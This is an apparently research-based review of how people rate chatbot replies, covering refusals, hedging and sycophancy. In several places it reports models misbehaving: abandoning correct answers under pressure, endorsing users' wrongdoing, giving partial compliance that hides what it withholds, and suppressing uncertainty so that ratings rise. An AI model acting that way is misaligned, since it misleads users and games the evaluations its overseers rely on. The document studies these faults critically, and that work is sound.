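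Ashktorab and colleagues summarise earlier research on robots, in which people found robots that apologised more likeable, but found robots more capable when the apology came with a plan to put things right. An apology alone might then make people like a chatbot more without making them think it more competent. An experimenter could test this by varying the apology and the correction separately. If "I'm sorry" raised ratings as much when the reservation time was still wrong as when it had been corrected, raters would be giving credit for the apology alone.

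### Refusals

Refusals are a harder test of the power of wording, because the user doesn't get what they asked for. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) collected 3,840 ratings from 480 people in the United States. Each person asked chatbots eight questions while playing an assigned role, half the time with a harmless motive and half with a malicious one. The questions themselves were innocent. For example, a participant might ask how vaccines work while playing a medical student, or while playing someone writing a speech that falsely claims vaccines are harmful.

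GPT-4o had written five kinds of reply in advance. A direct refusal declined without giving a reason, while an explained refusal gave one. A redirection declined but offered related information. Partial compliance gave general, deliberately vague information without saying that anything was missing. Full compliance answered the question. Participants rated the replies on seven-point scales, and the table shows how many points lower each kind scored than full compliance.

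| Reply | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | 3.68 | 3.45 | 2.36 | 2.63 |
| Explained refusal | 3.08 | 2.68 | 1.45 | 1.10 |
| Redirection | 2.79 | 2.74 | 1.71 | 1.77 |
| Partial compliance | 1.42 | 1.41 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

The first two rows give the best estimate of the effect of wording, because neither reply supplies what the user asked for. Adding a reason recovered 0.77 of the 3.45 points of satisfaction that a direct refusal lost, or about 22%. The rest was presumably not recovered because the user still had no answer. For ethical appropriateness, adding a reason recovered about 39% of the loss. Redirection, which offered some information but not what the user wanted, satisfied people no better than an explained refusal.

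Even this overstates the effect of manner alone, because a reason adds information as well as changing the wording. Partial compliance, which recovered 59% of the lost satisfaction, also gave the user some help as well as dropping the language of refusal. Zheng and colleagues conclude that how users see a refusal depends mainly on its form, but "form" here includes how much the reply tells them. The experiment has no two refusals that differ only in courtesy, so it can't show how a gentler tone or an added "I'm sorry" would affect satisfaction.

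Zheng and colleagues designed partial compliance to give an illusion of cooperation. Surprisingly, participants rated it at least as transparent about what it disclosed as a refusal that openly declined and gave its reasons. They noticed that it complied less than a full answer, but they saw only one reply to each question, so they could not see exactly what was missing. If a model should be open about what it withholds, partial compliance violates that norm and the explained refusal does not, but these ratings would not reveal the difference.

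The ratings of ethical appropriateness need similar care. The kind of reply accounted for about 22% of the variation in them, and the user's motive for only 0.04%. The small effect of motive is not enough to show that people accept a model helping someone with bad intentions, because the participants were only pretending to have those intentions and Zheng and colleagues had screened the replies for harmful content. An accurate account of how vaccines work, for example, poses little danger whoever receives it. Participants playing a malicious user were also rating the service they got in that role, and someone who might suffer from the user's plan could have rated it differently.

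Automated scorers ranked refusals differently from the participants. Zheng and colleagues tested five reward models and GPT-4o as an LLM judge, and these often ranked partial compliance below every other kind of refusal. Several ranked direct refusal first when the motive was malicious. Training a model on those scores would push it away from the refusals that participants liked best.

### The rater's own politeness

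Raters can be polite too. Reeves and Nass (1996) give the example of an author who calls a reader to ask how they liked the author's book. The reader will probably say it was fine, but might be less kind if someone else had called. Reeves and Nass argue that people are polite to machines in the same way.

*Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) reports two studies. In the first, 30 people did a task with a text-based computer and then evaluated its performance. They answered the evaluation questions on that computer, on another identical computer, or on paper. Those who answered on the same computer rated it more favourably.

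Later evidence gives less support to the idea that people are polite to computers. In *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, 25 people tried out handheld computers or a smartphone and reported fewer likes and more dislikes when the device was present. Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) attempted a conceptual replication with robots, but their data did not support the hypotheses. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) challenges the broader theory that people treat computers as social actors. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people made more effort to please or impress an interviewer when they believed it was human than when they believed it was a computer. This result is compatible with people being somewhat polite to computers, but less than they are to each other.

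These findings may not apply directly to chatbots. Unlike a desktop computer in the 1990s, a chatbot converses fluently and can thank its user for a thoughtful question. People might therefore feel more obliged to be polite to it, or they might have grown so used to chatbots that they feel no obligation at all.

If raters are polite to chatbots, this distorts a comparison only when they are more polite to some chatbots than to others. They would plausibly be more polite to a friendly one, so some of the friendly NAVI's six-point lead could come from raters returning its courtesy.

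An experimenter could test whether politeness inflates the friendly version's ratings by having the chatbot ask half the participants for a rating and a separate researcher ask the rest. If the friendly version's lead shrank when the researcher asked, part of that lead was probably politeness. Arena's voting page is closer to having the researcher ask, since the website collects the vote. A chatbot that ends its answer with "Did that help?" is closer to asking for its own rating.

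## Hedging and expressed confidence

People often hedge to be polite, as "you might want to check the oven" is gentler than "check the oven". But a hedge can also show how likely an answer is to be right. A rater who dislikes "perhaps" may be objecting to needless softness or to an honest admission of doubt, and a developer should remove the hedge in the first case but keep it in the second.

### Four ways to sound unsure

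Suppose a user asks what to take on a walk, and a fully confident reply would be "Take an umbrella." Here is the same advice in four weaker forms:

| Form | Reply |
|---|---|
| Calibrated statement of uncertainty | Take an umbrella, because there's about a 70% chance of rain. |
| Hedge used as courtesy | You might perhaps like to take an umbrella. |
| Vagueness | Take whatever suits the weather. |
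| Refusal | I can't advise you on what to take. |

A statement of uncertainty is calibrated if the stated chance matches how often the event happens. If a model gives a 70% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on about seven in ten of them. The courtesy hedge is only polite and doesn't depend on the chance of rain. The vague reply contains no hedge and sounds confident, but the user still doesn't know whether to take an umbrella. The refusal is reasonable if the model has no forecast and annoying if it has one.

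A fair rater would usually prefer the calibrated statement to a bare "Take an umbrella", because it adds true and useful information. The vague reply deserves a low rating, and the courtesy hedge is mostly a matter of taste. So a finding that raters "dislike hedging" is hard to interpret until we know which kind of hedge they saw.

Hedges that express uncertainty are easy to confuse with hedges that express politeness because both use the same words. "You may need an umbrella" could mean that the speaker is unsure whether it will rain, or it could be a polite way to give advice. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) notes that expressions of uncertainty can signal hesitancy, attribute information to a source or acknowledge a limitation. Earlier research cited by Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* found that people broadly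 agree on what probability a word like "probably" stands for, so confidence expressed in words can be calibrated, as it can in numbers.

Researchers sometimes put several of the forms on one scale. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) built its dataset by having a language model write each answer at five levels of confidence, from high confidence down to complete uncertainty, where the model declined to reply. That order makes sense for trivia, but elsewhere a refusal need not reflect doubt, since a model can decline to explain how to pick a lock even if it would have explained every step correctly.

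### Assertive replies and unnoticed errors

Hosking and colleagues ran the founding experiments on this subject in 2023 and published them in 2024. They first asked how far an overall score reflects particular faults. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 texts for ten kinds of error. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, mostly written by language models. Another group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score more than any other fault. Factual errors and misrepresentations of what the user had written lowered it much less.

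In this experiment, raters found extra factual errors in "distractors", which were replies to a different prompt, included to check raters' attention. Raters scored the distractors below the properly matched reply over 97% of the time, so they were evidently reading. Yet they also found more self-contradictions in the distractors, which a mismatch with the prompt can't cause. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a first impression and then find errors to match it. If so, raters' error counts can be biased, and a study of confident wording needs some other measure of accuracy.

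In the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave five models instructions that changed the tone of their replies. One instruction asked for cautious, defensive and uncertain replies, as if the model were unfamiliar with the topic. Another asked for authoritative and persuasive replies, a third for simple language and a fourth for complex language. Some replies had no special instruction. One group of raters gave overall scores, a second marked errors and a third rated how assertive and complex each reply was. None of the raters saw the instructions. Hosking and colleagues also checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves, to estimate how many errors there really were.

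Assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68, so the two share a little under half of their variance (0.68² ≈ 0.46). Complexity correlated with quality at 0.53. Because different people rated assertiveness and quality, a single rater's mood can't have raised both scores.

The correlation doesn't show that assertive wording caused the higher scores. People may see a reply as more assertive because it is good, especially since the rating instructions asked how "assertive and persuasive" it was, and good answers tend to persuade. The hidden instructions also changed the content of the replies. When a user asked how to make sloe gin, one model under the uncertain instruction said it knew little about it and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. A rater had reason to mark that reply down for failing to answer the question, regardless of its cautious tone. The uncertain instruction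 also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

Comparing the two sets of error counts avoids much of this problem. The table excludes refusals and gives the percentage of replies with each kind of error.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, raters | Factual errors, researchers | Misrepresented the request, raters | Misrepresented the request, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
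| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The researchers found about twice as many factual errors in the assertive replies as in the uncertain ones, while the raters found less than a third as many. If the raters had been responding to accuracy, they would also have found more errors in the assertive replies. Complex language had no such effect on the raters, who found similar numbers of factual errors in simple and complex replies.

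The researchers' figures are rough. If they spread their 300 examples evenly over the five conditions, each percentage is based on at most 60 replies, and the doubling is perhaps from seven replies to fifteen. Uncertain replies also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong, and errors in the assertive replies may have been harder to spot for reasons other than tone. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too wide for a few replies to explain.

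### Admitted limits and hedges in preference data

Outside the laboratory, users seem to dislike a model that admits it can't do something. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, analysed about 5,200 pairs of replies on which visitors to Chatbot Arena had voted. GPT-4-Turbo scored each reply on nearly all of 29 properties, such as "friendly", "lengthy" and "admit limits". For each property *i*, the researchers then set φ_i to +1 if reply A had more of it, −1 if reply B did and 0 if they were equal, and fitted this formula:

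P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₉φ₂₉)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the gap in score split into 29 parts. The weight α_i measures how much voters like property *i* when the others are equal. A weight of zero gives a 50% chance of winning, and a negative weight gives less.

Li and colleagues found that admitting limits was among the three properties voters liked least in all nine groups of prompts they report, including requests for advice, factual questions and unsafe requests. The same voters were fairly tolerant of mistakes. When two replies were otherwise equal, the one with fewer severe errors had a 63% chance of winning. The figure was 52% for moderate errors and 49% for minor ones, so having fewer minor errors gave a reply no advantage.

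"Admit limits" covers several of the four forms, though. It includes honest statements, such as a model saying it can't see today's news, but also admissions of limits in response to unsafe requests, which are usually refusals. Li and colleagues found the dislike especially clear for unsafe requests, and they interpret it as users' urgent desire to have every query addressed. On that reading, voters objected more to the missing answer than to the modest wording. The formula also assumes that each property acts independently, so it can't show whether voters mind an admitted limit less when the reply goes on to help.

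Later work confirms that refusals weigh heavily in ratings. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 29,347 replies that 1,396 people had rated in the PRISM dataset. In a survey beforehand, these people scored how much various qualities mattered to them, giving factual accuracy an average of 89 out of 100. Yet refusal language and other features missing from the survey were at least as strongly associated with ratings as textual measures of the qualities it included. But Zhang and colleagues found that annotators often disagreed about refusals, even when both replies in a pair were refusals.

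In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched for "weakeners" such as "I'm not sure" and "strengtheners" such as "I'm certain" in four datasets that developers had used to train a reward model. Weakeners appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. If the datasets contain equal numbers of chosen and rejected texts, a text with a weakener was chosen about 47% of the time, which is a small disadvantage. One of the datasets was synthetic, so people may not have made all the choices.

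Strengtheners were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, and plain statements did best. Raters therefore seem to penalise expressed doubt without rewarding expressed certainty, so a model can satisfy them by not expressing its uncertainty.

This preference is partly reasonable for someone with no other information, because a hedge can be evidence of a mistake. Zhou and colleagues also tested nine language models on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. Answers with a strengthener were right 53% of the time, and answers with a weakener only 32%. Models don't always hedge more when they are less accurate, though. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites earlier research that found models were less accurate in English when they expressed certainty. But if hedged answers lose because they are more often wrong,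 we can't tell from the counts in preference data how much the hedge itself contributed to the loss.

### Changing only the hedge

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) come much closer to isolating the effect of hedging in *I'm Not Sure, But…*. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got four questions right and four wrong. For two of the groups, half the answers opened with a hedge instead of "Yes" or "No", and the rest of the answer stayed the same. One group saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and the other saw impersonal ones ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). The hedged answers were chosen at random, so a hedge did not indicate a mistake.

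| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Wish to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges made a statistically reliable difference on all four measures. People trusted the answers less and were less keen to use the search engine, which one participant called "very non-committal", but they answered more questions correctly. Impersonal hedges had no reliable effect compared with no hedges, so a developer could keep users happy by choosing impersonal hedges, even though they do less to protect users.

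The improvement came from the four questions that the AI got wrong. On those, 33.0% of participants who saw the AI's answers without hedges found the right answer, compared with 47.8% of those who saw first-person hedges and 64.7% of those who had no AI. On the questions that the AI got right, hedging did no overall harm. The first-person group was also better at resisting wrong answers that carried no hedge, getting 43.6% of those questions right. Seeing some hedges had apparently made people warier of all the answers, although this part of the analysis was exploratory.

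Kim and colleagues also asked participants why the AI expressed uncertainty. Of the 186 who had seen hedges, 102 thought the AI couldn't answer the question, for instance because it had found conflicting information. A few thought it was trying to seem thoughtful, avoiding liability or following a rule against giving medical advice. So different people read much the same words as real uncertainty, good manners or something close to a refusal.

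A hedge is meant to make readers less confident in an answer, but it confounds ratings when readers also think less of the reply for including it. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. One hedges only its 40 wrong answers, and the other never hedges. If raters can't check the answers, and approve of 80% of plain replies but only 60% of hedged ones, the honest model gets 60 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.6 = 72 approvals, while the overconfident one gets 80 because it never admits doubt.

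Users can learn to value well-placed hedges if they find out whether the answers were right. Zhou and colleagues had people play a trivia game about capital cities with an AI agent. Players earned a point for relying on the agent when it was right, lost one for relying on it when it was wrong, and scored nothing if they chose to look the answer up instead. When the agent hedged only its wrong answers, the players made the right decision 97% of the time.

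In another version, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers early in the game. Players made the right decision in 76% of the early rounds and 86% of the later ones, even though Marvin's expressed confidence matched its accuracy by then. When Marvin instead hedged five correct answers early on, players were right in 66% of the early rounds but 98% of the later ones. The confident errors therefore did more lasting damage than the hedged correct answers. Each version had only 25 players. People who rate a chatbot's replies also seldom get the feedback on accuracy that these players had.

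Zhou and colleagues also tested how people read unhedged answers. In a version that showed only the opening words of each reply, players relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings like "I'm certain". A model that never mentions its doubts will therefore seem confident, even if it never claims to be.

More recent evidence mostly agrees, but shows that the effect of hedging depends heavily on which turns are hedged. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) hedged exactly the turns where an AI partner was wrong. People's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct turns hardly changed. When the model's own uncertainty determined which turns were hedged, only 69% of the hedged turns were wrong. Acceptance of the correct turns that were hedged fell from 87% to 49%, though this difference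 was not statistically reliable.

In contrast, *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* cites a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which medium levels of expressed uncertainty increased trust. It's plausible that a modest hedge can make a speaker seem careful, while repeated hedging makes them seem useless.

Hedging usually lowers approval of answers to factual questions. The size of the effect is unclear, because the raw preference data show only a slight disadvantage and the larger effects come from studies of trust and acceptance rather than ratings. But where honest models hedge more than overconfident ones, raters will tend to score the honest models lower.

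### Contested moral questions

The effect might reverse on moral questions. A rater who would find "Paris is perhaps the capital of France" absurd may welcome "perhaps" in a reply about abortion, as a sign of fairness to people who disagree. There is also no record of outcomes to check a moral reply against, whereas 70% forecasts of rain can be checked against how often it rained.

A vague reply can pass as a balanced one. If a user asks whether it is wrong to eat meat, a balanced reply might weigh the suffering of farmed animals against the livelihoods and traditions that depend on farming. A vague reply might call it a complex issue on which people hold many views. Neither reply takes a side, but only the balanced one helps the user think through the question, because it gives them specific considerations to weigh.

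Some evidence for a reversal comes from Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, who also used the PRISM conversations. An automatic classifier estimated the probability that each reply showed various qualities, including reasoning and nuance, which the researchers combined into one measure. Their results imply that a ten-point rise in this measure increased the odds of a reply getting the top score by about 8% in ordinary conversations, 14% in conversations about values and 16% in conversations about controversial topics. (They report 12%, 27% and 33%, but they got these by dividing the effect of a hundred-point rise by ten, which overstates the effect of a smaller one.)

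People seemed to value nuance more when the topic was contested. But nuance here means including several points of view or useful detail, and a reply can do that without hedging. The measure also includes reasoning, so voters may have liked good arguments. The study was observational, and replies that scored high on the measure probably differed from the rest in other ways.

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested balance directly in a much larger experiment. They had 7,434 people in the United States rate replies on 20 divisive issues, such as abortion and gun control. Some replies argued for one side, while others gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence acknowledging trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. Participants didn't know which model had written a reply or what instructions it had followed.

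The balanced replies did well with both sides, whose approval differed by less than 5% on average. But they scored slightly lower, by less than 10%, than one-sided replies that agreed with the participant. When an evaluation pools raters from both sides, a balanced reply could easily rank first, because a one-sided reply will put off the raters it argues against.

This experiment doesn't show that people like hedges on moral questions, because Stray and colleagues didn't vary the confidence of the wording while keeping the arguments the same. A reply can argue each side confidently without hedging. Participants' ratings of fairness and bias also correlated strongly with approval, so a high fairness rating may mostly reflect how much the participant liked the reply.

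The votes that Li and colleagues analysed are some evidence against a reversal. Admitting limits was one of the least popular properties in replies to a group of prompts that combined small talk with requests for value judgments, too. It was also unpopular when users had expressed an opinion. But these voters may have been rejecting refusals to discuss the topic, and might still have liked a reply that discussed it cautiously.

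Developers already take precautions against vague replies that pass as balanced. The LLM judge in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scores replies for political slant and separately for helpfulness, to stop a model from earning a good result with shallow or fence-sitting replies. This precaution is sensible because a reply with no content has no slant, and the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested tended to favour vague replies. But this evidence doesn't show how often human raters mistake fence-sitting for balance.

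The case for a reversal is therefore suggestive at best. People value hearing several points of view on contested questions, and this may make them somewhat more favorable to words like "perhaps", but the experiments haven't separated the two effects. The possibility matters most for moral questions that aren't contested. A model might tell the user who took credit for a colleague's work, "It could perhaps be argued that your colleague deserves some of the credit." If raters mistook that hedging for fairness, they would reward the model for weakening advice it should have given plainly.

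## Deference: agreement, praise and giving way

A model can tell the user who took credit for a colleague's work that they did nothing wrong, which is worse than hedging its advice. Raters might like that reply because it sounds kind or because it takes the user's side. Taking the user's side is one form of deference, which means giving way to a user's opinion, self-image or objections.

### Three forms of deference

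Suppose a user has written a 1,500-word speech for a friend's wedding. It includes a long story about the groom's ex-girlfriend, and the user wants a model's opinion. The model could defer in three ways:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Endorsing the user's opinion or action | "Yes, keep the story about the ex-girlfriend." |
| Praising the user | "You have a real gift for storytelling." |
| Abandoning a correct answer when challenged | The model says the speech will last ten minutes, the user insists on five, and the model agrees that it will last five. |

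A reply can agree, praise or give way without doing the other two. For example, "You have a real gift for storytelling, but cut the ex-girlfriend" praises the user without endorsing the plan to mention her. Endorsing a plan and abandoning an answer are conduct, while praise can be either a courtesy ("Great question!") or a claim that the user may act on ("This speech is ready").

Deference can be reasonable. The story might be charming, and users who object are sometimes right. Deference becomes sycophancy when the facts or the relevant norm don't warrant it, so anyone measuring sycophancy needs a standard for what is warranted. Researchers can check the length of the speech with arithmetic, since 1,500 words at 150 words a minute take ten minutes, but for the ex-girlfriend they have to rely on somebody's judgment.

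Some researchers avoid that difficulty by studying only beliefs they can check. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, count a reply as sycophantic if it affirms a belief the user stated, whether or not it is correct. They ask a model each question with and without a wrong belief attached, such as "I think the answer is X". If a model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong without the belief and 35 wrong with it, the belief accounts for the extra 15.

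*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu et al., 2026) defines social sycophancy more broadly, as excessive preservation of the user's face, which in Brown and Levinson's theory means their public self-image. This definition covers cases that the narrow one misses, such as when a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you". The reply contradicts the user's stated belief but protects their self-image.

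Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, instead sort sycophancy by whether the reply affirms a fact, a judgment or a feeling. They also point out that flattery doesn't require a false statement, because a flatterer can exaggerate or leave out faults. For example, a user may really have a gift for storytelling and still need to hear that their speech is too long.

The forms of deference are also distinct in models' behaviour. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini with four personas. The default had no persona instructions. The accuracy-first persona was told to judge claims on their merits while staying respectful. The "soft" sycophantic persona was told to be supportive and disagree only gently, and the "hard" one was told to agree even at the expense of accuracy.

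| Test | Accuracy-first | Default | Soft sycophantic | Hard sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told both parties to the same conflict that they weren't in the wrong | 19% | 25% | 41% | 63% |
| Gave more positive feedback on a piece of work when the user said they liked it | 65% | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| Had the correct answer after repeated challenges | 82% | 60% | 45% | 9% |
| Answered general knowledge questions correctly without a challenge | 53% | 54% | 54% | 54% |

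In the second row, 50% would mean that what the user liked made no difference to the feedback. The hard persona endorsed users and abandoned answers far more than the default did, but its feedback depended no more on what users liked. The last row suggests that it had the same knowledge as the others but abandoned correct answers under pressure. The kind of pressure also mattered, since even the hard persona made an incorrect change only 15% of the time when a user merely questioned an answer.

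In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence that people reward deference, finding that preference data favour replies that match the user's beliefs. According to Naveed and Fain, people can prefer such replies even when the replies are no more truthful. But these replies may also be friendlier, so the data alone can't show whether people preferred the agreement or the tone.

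### Endorsement and warmth, varied separately

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, endorsed what users had done or planned to do. An LLM judge sorted the replies, and the researchers calculated the share of endorsements among those that took a clear position.

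The models answered 11,587 queries of three kinds. The first were 3,027 requests for advice. People endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models exceeded that rate by 48%. The second were 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had ruled against all of these writers, but the models endorsed 51% of them. The third were 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47%.

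The paper's main result is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This is apparently a gap in percentage points, since it matches the average of 48, 51 and 47. In the Reddit result, the human rate was 0% because the researchers picked only posts where the crowd had ruled against the writer, so any judge who sometimes disagreed with the crowd would have scored above 0%.

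Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested how endorsement affects the person who receives it. In studies 2a and 2b, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas adapted from the Reddit posts, without knowing the community's verdict. They read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. In study 3, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The last three columns show how many points endorsement added on 1-to-7 scales.

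| Study | People | What else varied | Quality of the reply | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 804 | Warm or neutral tone | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| 2b | 801 | Labelled as written by a person or an AI | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| 3 | 800 | Nothing | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

People rated endorsing replies roughly 9 to 15% higher in quality. In studies 2a and 3, they also trusted the AI more after an endorsing reply and were about 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions.

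Study 2a is the important one for separating conduct from manner, because Cheng and colleagues used a factorial design, pairing each level of endorsement with each tone. This is like collecting ratings for all four replies in the example about giving a colleague credit, instead of only the warm evasive one and the blunt honest one. The warm replies were informal, emotional and personal, while the neutral ones sounded like a machine. Tone had no reliable effect of its own on any outcome, including quality.

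Endorsement therefore influenced these ratings more than friendliness did. In Study 2b, all replies used a neutral tone, yet endorsement still raised quality ratings by 0.90 points, so warmth can't explain the preference. Correcting the ratings for tone would leave this preference in place, because endorsement is conduct rather than tone.

This doesn't prove that friendliness has no effect. The estimate of 0.64 for endorsement has a margin of error of about a third of a point, and the estimate for tone presumably has a similar one. The friendly version of NAVI, the chatbot that gave directions to an embassy, scored 6 points higher than the direct version on a scale with a range of 114. That is equivalent to about 0.3 points on a scale from 1 to 7, and study 2a could easily have missed an effect of that size.

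Tone did change the effect of endorsement on moral trust (belief in the AI's integrity). Endorsement raised moral trust by 0.61 points, but a warm tone reduced this gain by 0.57. If the 0.61 refers to the neutral tone, as is usual in such analyses, endorsement in a warm tone barely raised moral trust. People may have found it easier to believe in the integrity of an AI that took their side without being effusive.

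In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that endorsing replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Some participants may also have thought the endorsing reply was correct, since they didn't know the community's verdict and GPT-4o had sided with the writer in all four dilemmas. But the replies moved participants' verdicts by as much as two points, so many participants can't have had firm opinions beforehand.

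Participants often described the endorsing models as "objective" or "fair", so they may not have noticed any deference. The endorsement also affected the other person in the conflict. When participants wrote to that person, 50% of those who had read an endorsing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a disapproving one.

### Endorsement compared with what?

Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement only with disapproval, without a neutral condition, partly because participants often took attempts at a neutral reply as implicit approval. Participants may therefore have rated endorsement higher because they liked approval, disliked criticism or both. All the participants lived in the United States and were fluent in English, and Reddit users had set the standard for who was in the wrong. People in places with different norms about criticism and saving face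 might respond differently.

*Science*, which published the study, later printed a letter about it, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (Meng, 2026). Meng accepts that endorsement caused the changes in the experiments and calls sycophancy a predictable by-product of training on users' preferences, but questions the human baselines. In a passage quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Meng argues that highly rated online comments and expert answers may not resemble ordinary social life, where people flatter each other too.

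In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* (2026), Cheng and colleagues concede that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. They defend using strangers with no stake in the conflict as their baseline, on the grounds that many users expect a neutral outside opinion. They add that a baseline of paid crowdworkers gave similar results, but leave open whether a baseline of the user's friends would.

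Meng's objection applies to the measured gap between how often models endorse users and how often people do. If friends endorse each other more than strangers do, comparing models with friends would shrink that gap. But the experiments compared two kinds of reply, so their results don't depend on a human baseline.

The letter also warns that reducing sycophancy could make AI seem less empathetic. In the reply quoted by Simanaitis, Cheng and colleagues note that study 2a separated sycophancy from a warm, friendly style and that the style did not account for the effects. This suggests that developers could remove unwarranted endorsement and keep the warmth.

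The developer might still lose some perceived empathy, because people seem to experience agreement itself as emotional support. In one of the five studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 391 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic chatbot or an impartial one, both given the same instructions about tone. People rated the sycophantic one about half a standard deviation higher for emotional support and almost three-quarters higher for validating them, but their ratings for practical advice and new perspectives did not reliably differ.

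### When praise makes agreement look false

Agreement and praise often come together, as in "You're absolutely right, and what a thoughtful point!" In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) tested whether praise makes agreement more convincing. They had 224 people in the United States discuss driverless cars with one of four chatbots based on GPT-4o. Every chatbot began with a balanced overview and asked for the user's opinion. Two then argued for the user's side, while the other two continued to give both sides. In each pair, one chatbot praised the user and the other kept a neutral, professional tone.

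Participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale, for example by saying whether it was pretending in order to please them.

| | Adopts the user's opinion | Keeps giving both sides |
|---|---|---|
| **Praises the user** | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| **Neutral tone** | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement seemed less authentic than balance when it came with praise, but more authentic when it didn't. The statistical evidence supports the contrast between these two differences. Judging by the standard errors, neither difference is reliable by itself, which is unsurprising with only about 56 people per chatbot.

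Sun and Wang conclude that praise combined with agreement lowered trust and that neutral agreement raised it. They inferred this from a mediation analysis, which estimates how much the chatbot's behaviour changed its perceived authenticity and how closely trust followed authenticity, then combines the two. Their other analyses found that praise increased trust by making the chatbot seem more like a social presence, and that agreement increased it by making people less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws. Praising and agreeing together therefore lowered trust in one way and raised it in two others, and these separate estimates don't give the net effect.

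The praise also may not have stood out much. The researchers wrote instructions to make the tones as different as possible, but participants rated the praising chatbots an average of 4.97 for being complimentary and friendly, and the neutral ones 4.81. Given the reported standard errors, a gap this small wouldn't ordinarily be reliable, although the paper reports that it was. The praising chatbots were also less formal, which may explain part of the result.

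The participants' comments make the pattern more plausible. Among those whose chatbot praised and agreed with them, 26 were sceptical, and one compared the chatbot to a "yes man". A participant whose chatbot agreed in a neutral tone thought it agreed because he was making good points. Neutral agreement may be more persuasive because people don't recognise it as deference. The result for moral trust in study 2a by Cheng and colleagues is consistent with this.

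However, people can enjoy flattery without believing it. Du and colleagues cite studies in which flattery from a computer improved people's mood and their evaluations even when they recognised it as insincere. Praise might therefore raise a chatbot's satisfaction score while lowering its trust score, and researchers who ask about only one would miss the effect on the other.

### Do people want more deference?

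When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose among AI systems, most chose the deferential one. In their last study, 500 people had short conversations about a personal situation with three unlabelled systems, all based on GPT-4o. One was sycophantic and agreed with the user, one was impartial, and one challenged the user's reasoning. When asked which they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic system. The paper's test statistic implies that the other two received 25.0% and 20.4%.

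People who chose the sycophantic system tended to say that it understood them best and, compared with those who chose the challenging system, that it was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Its appeal doesn't seem to wear off quickly. In a separate three-week study, people assigned to the sycophantic system kept rating their conversations as more helpful than people assigned to the impartial or challenging systems did.

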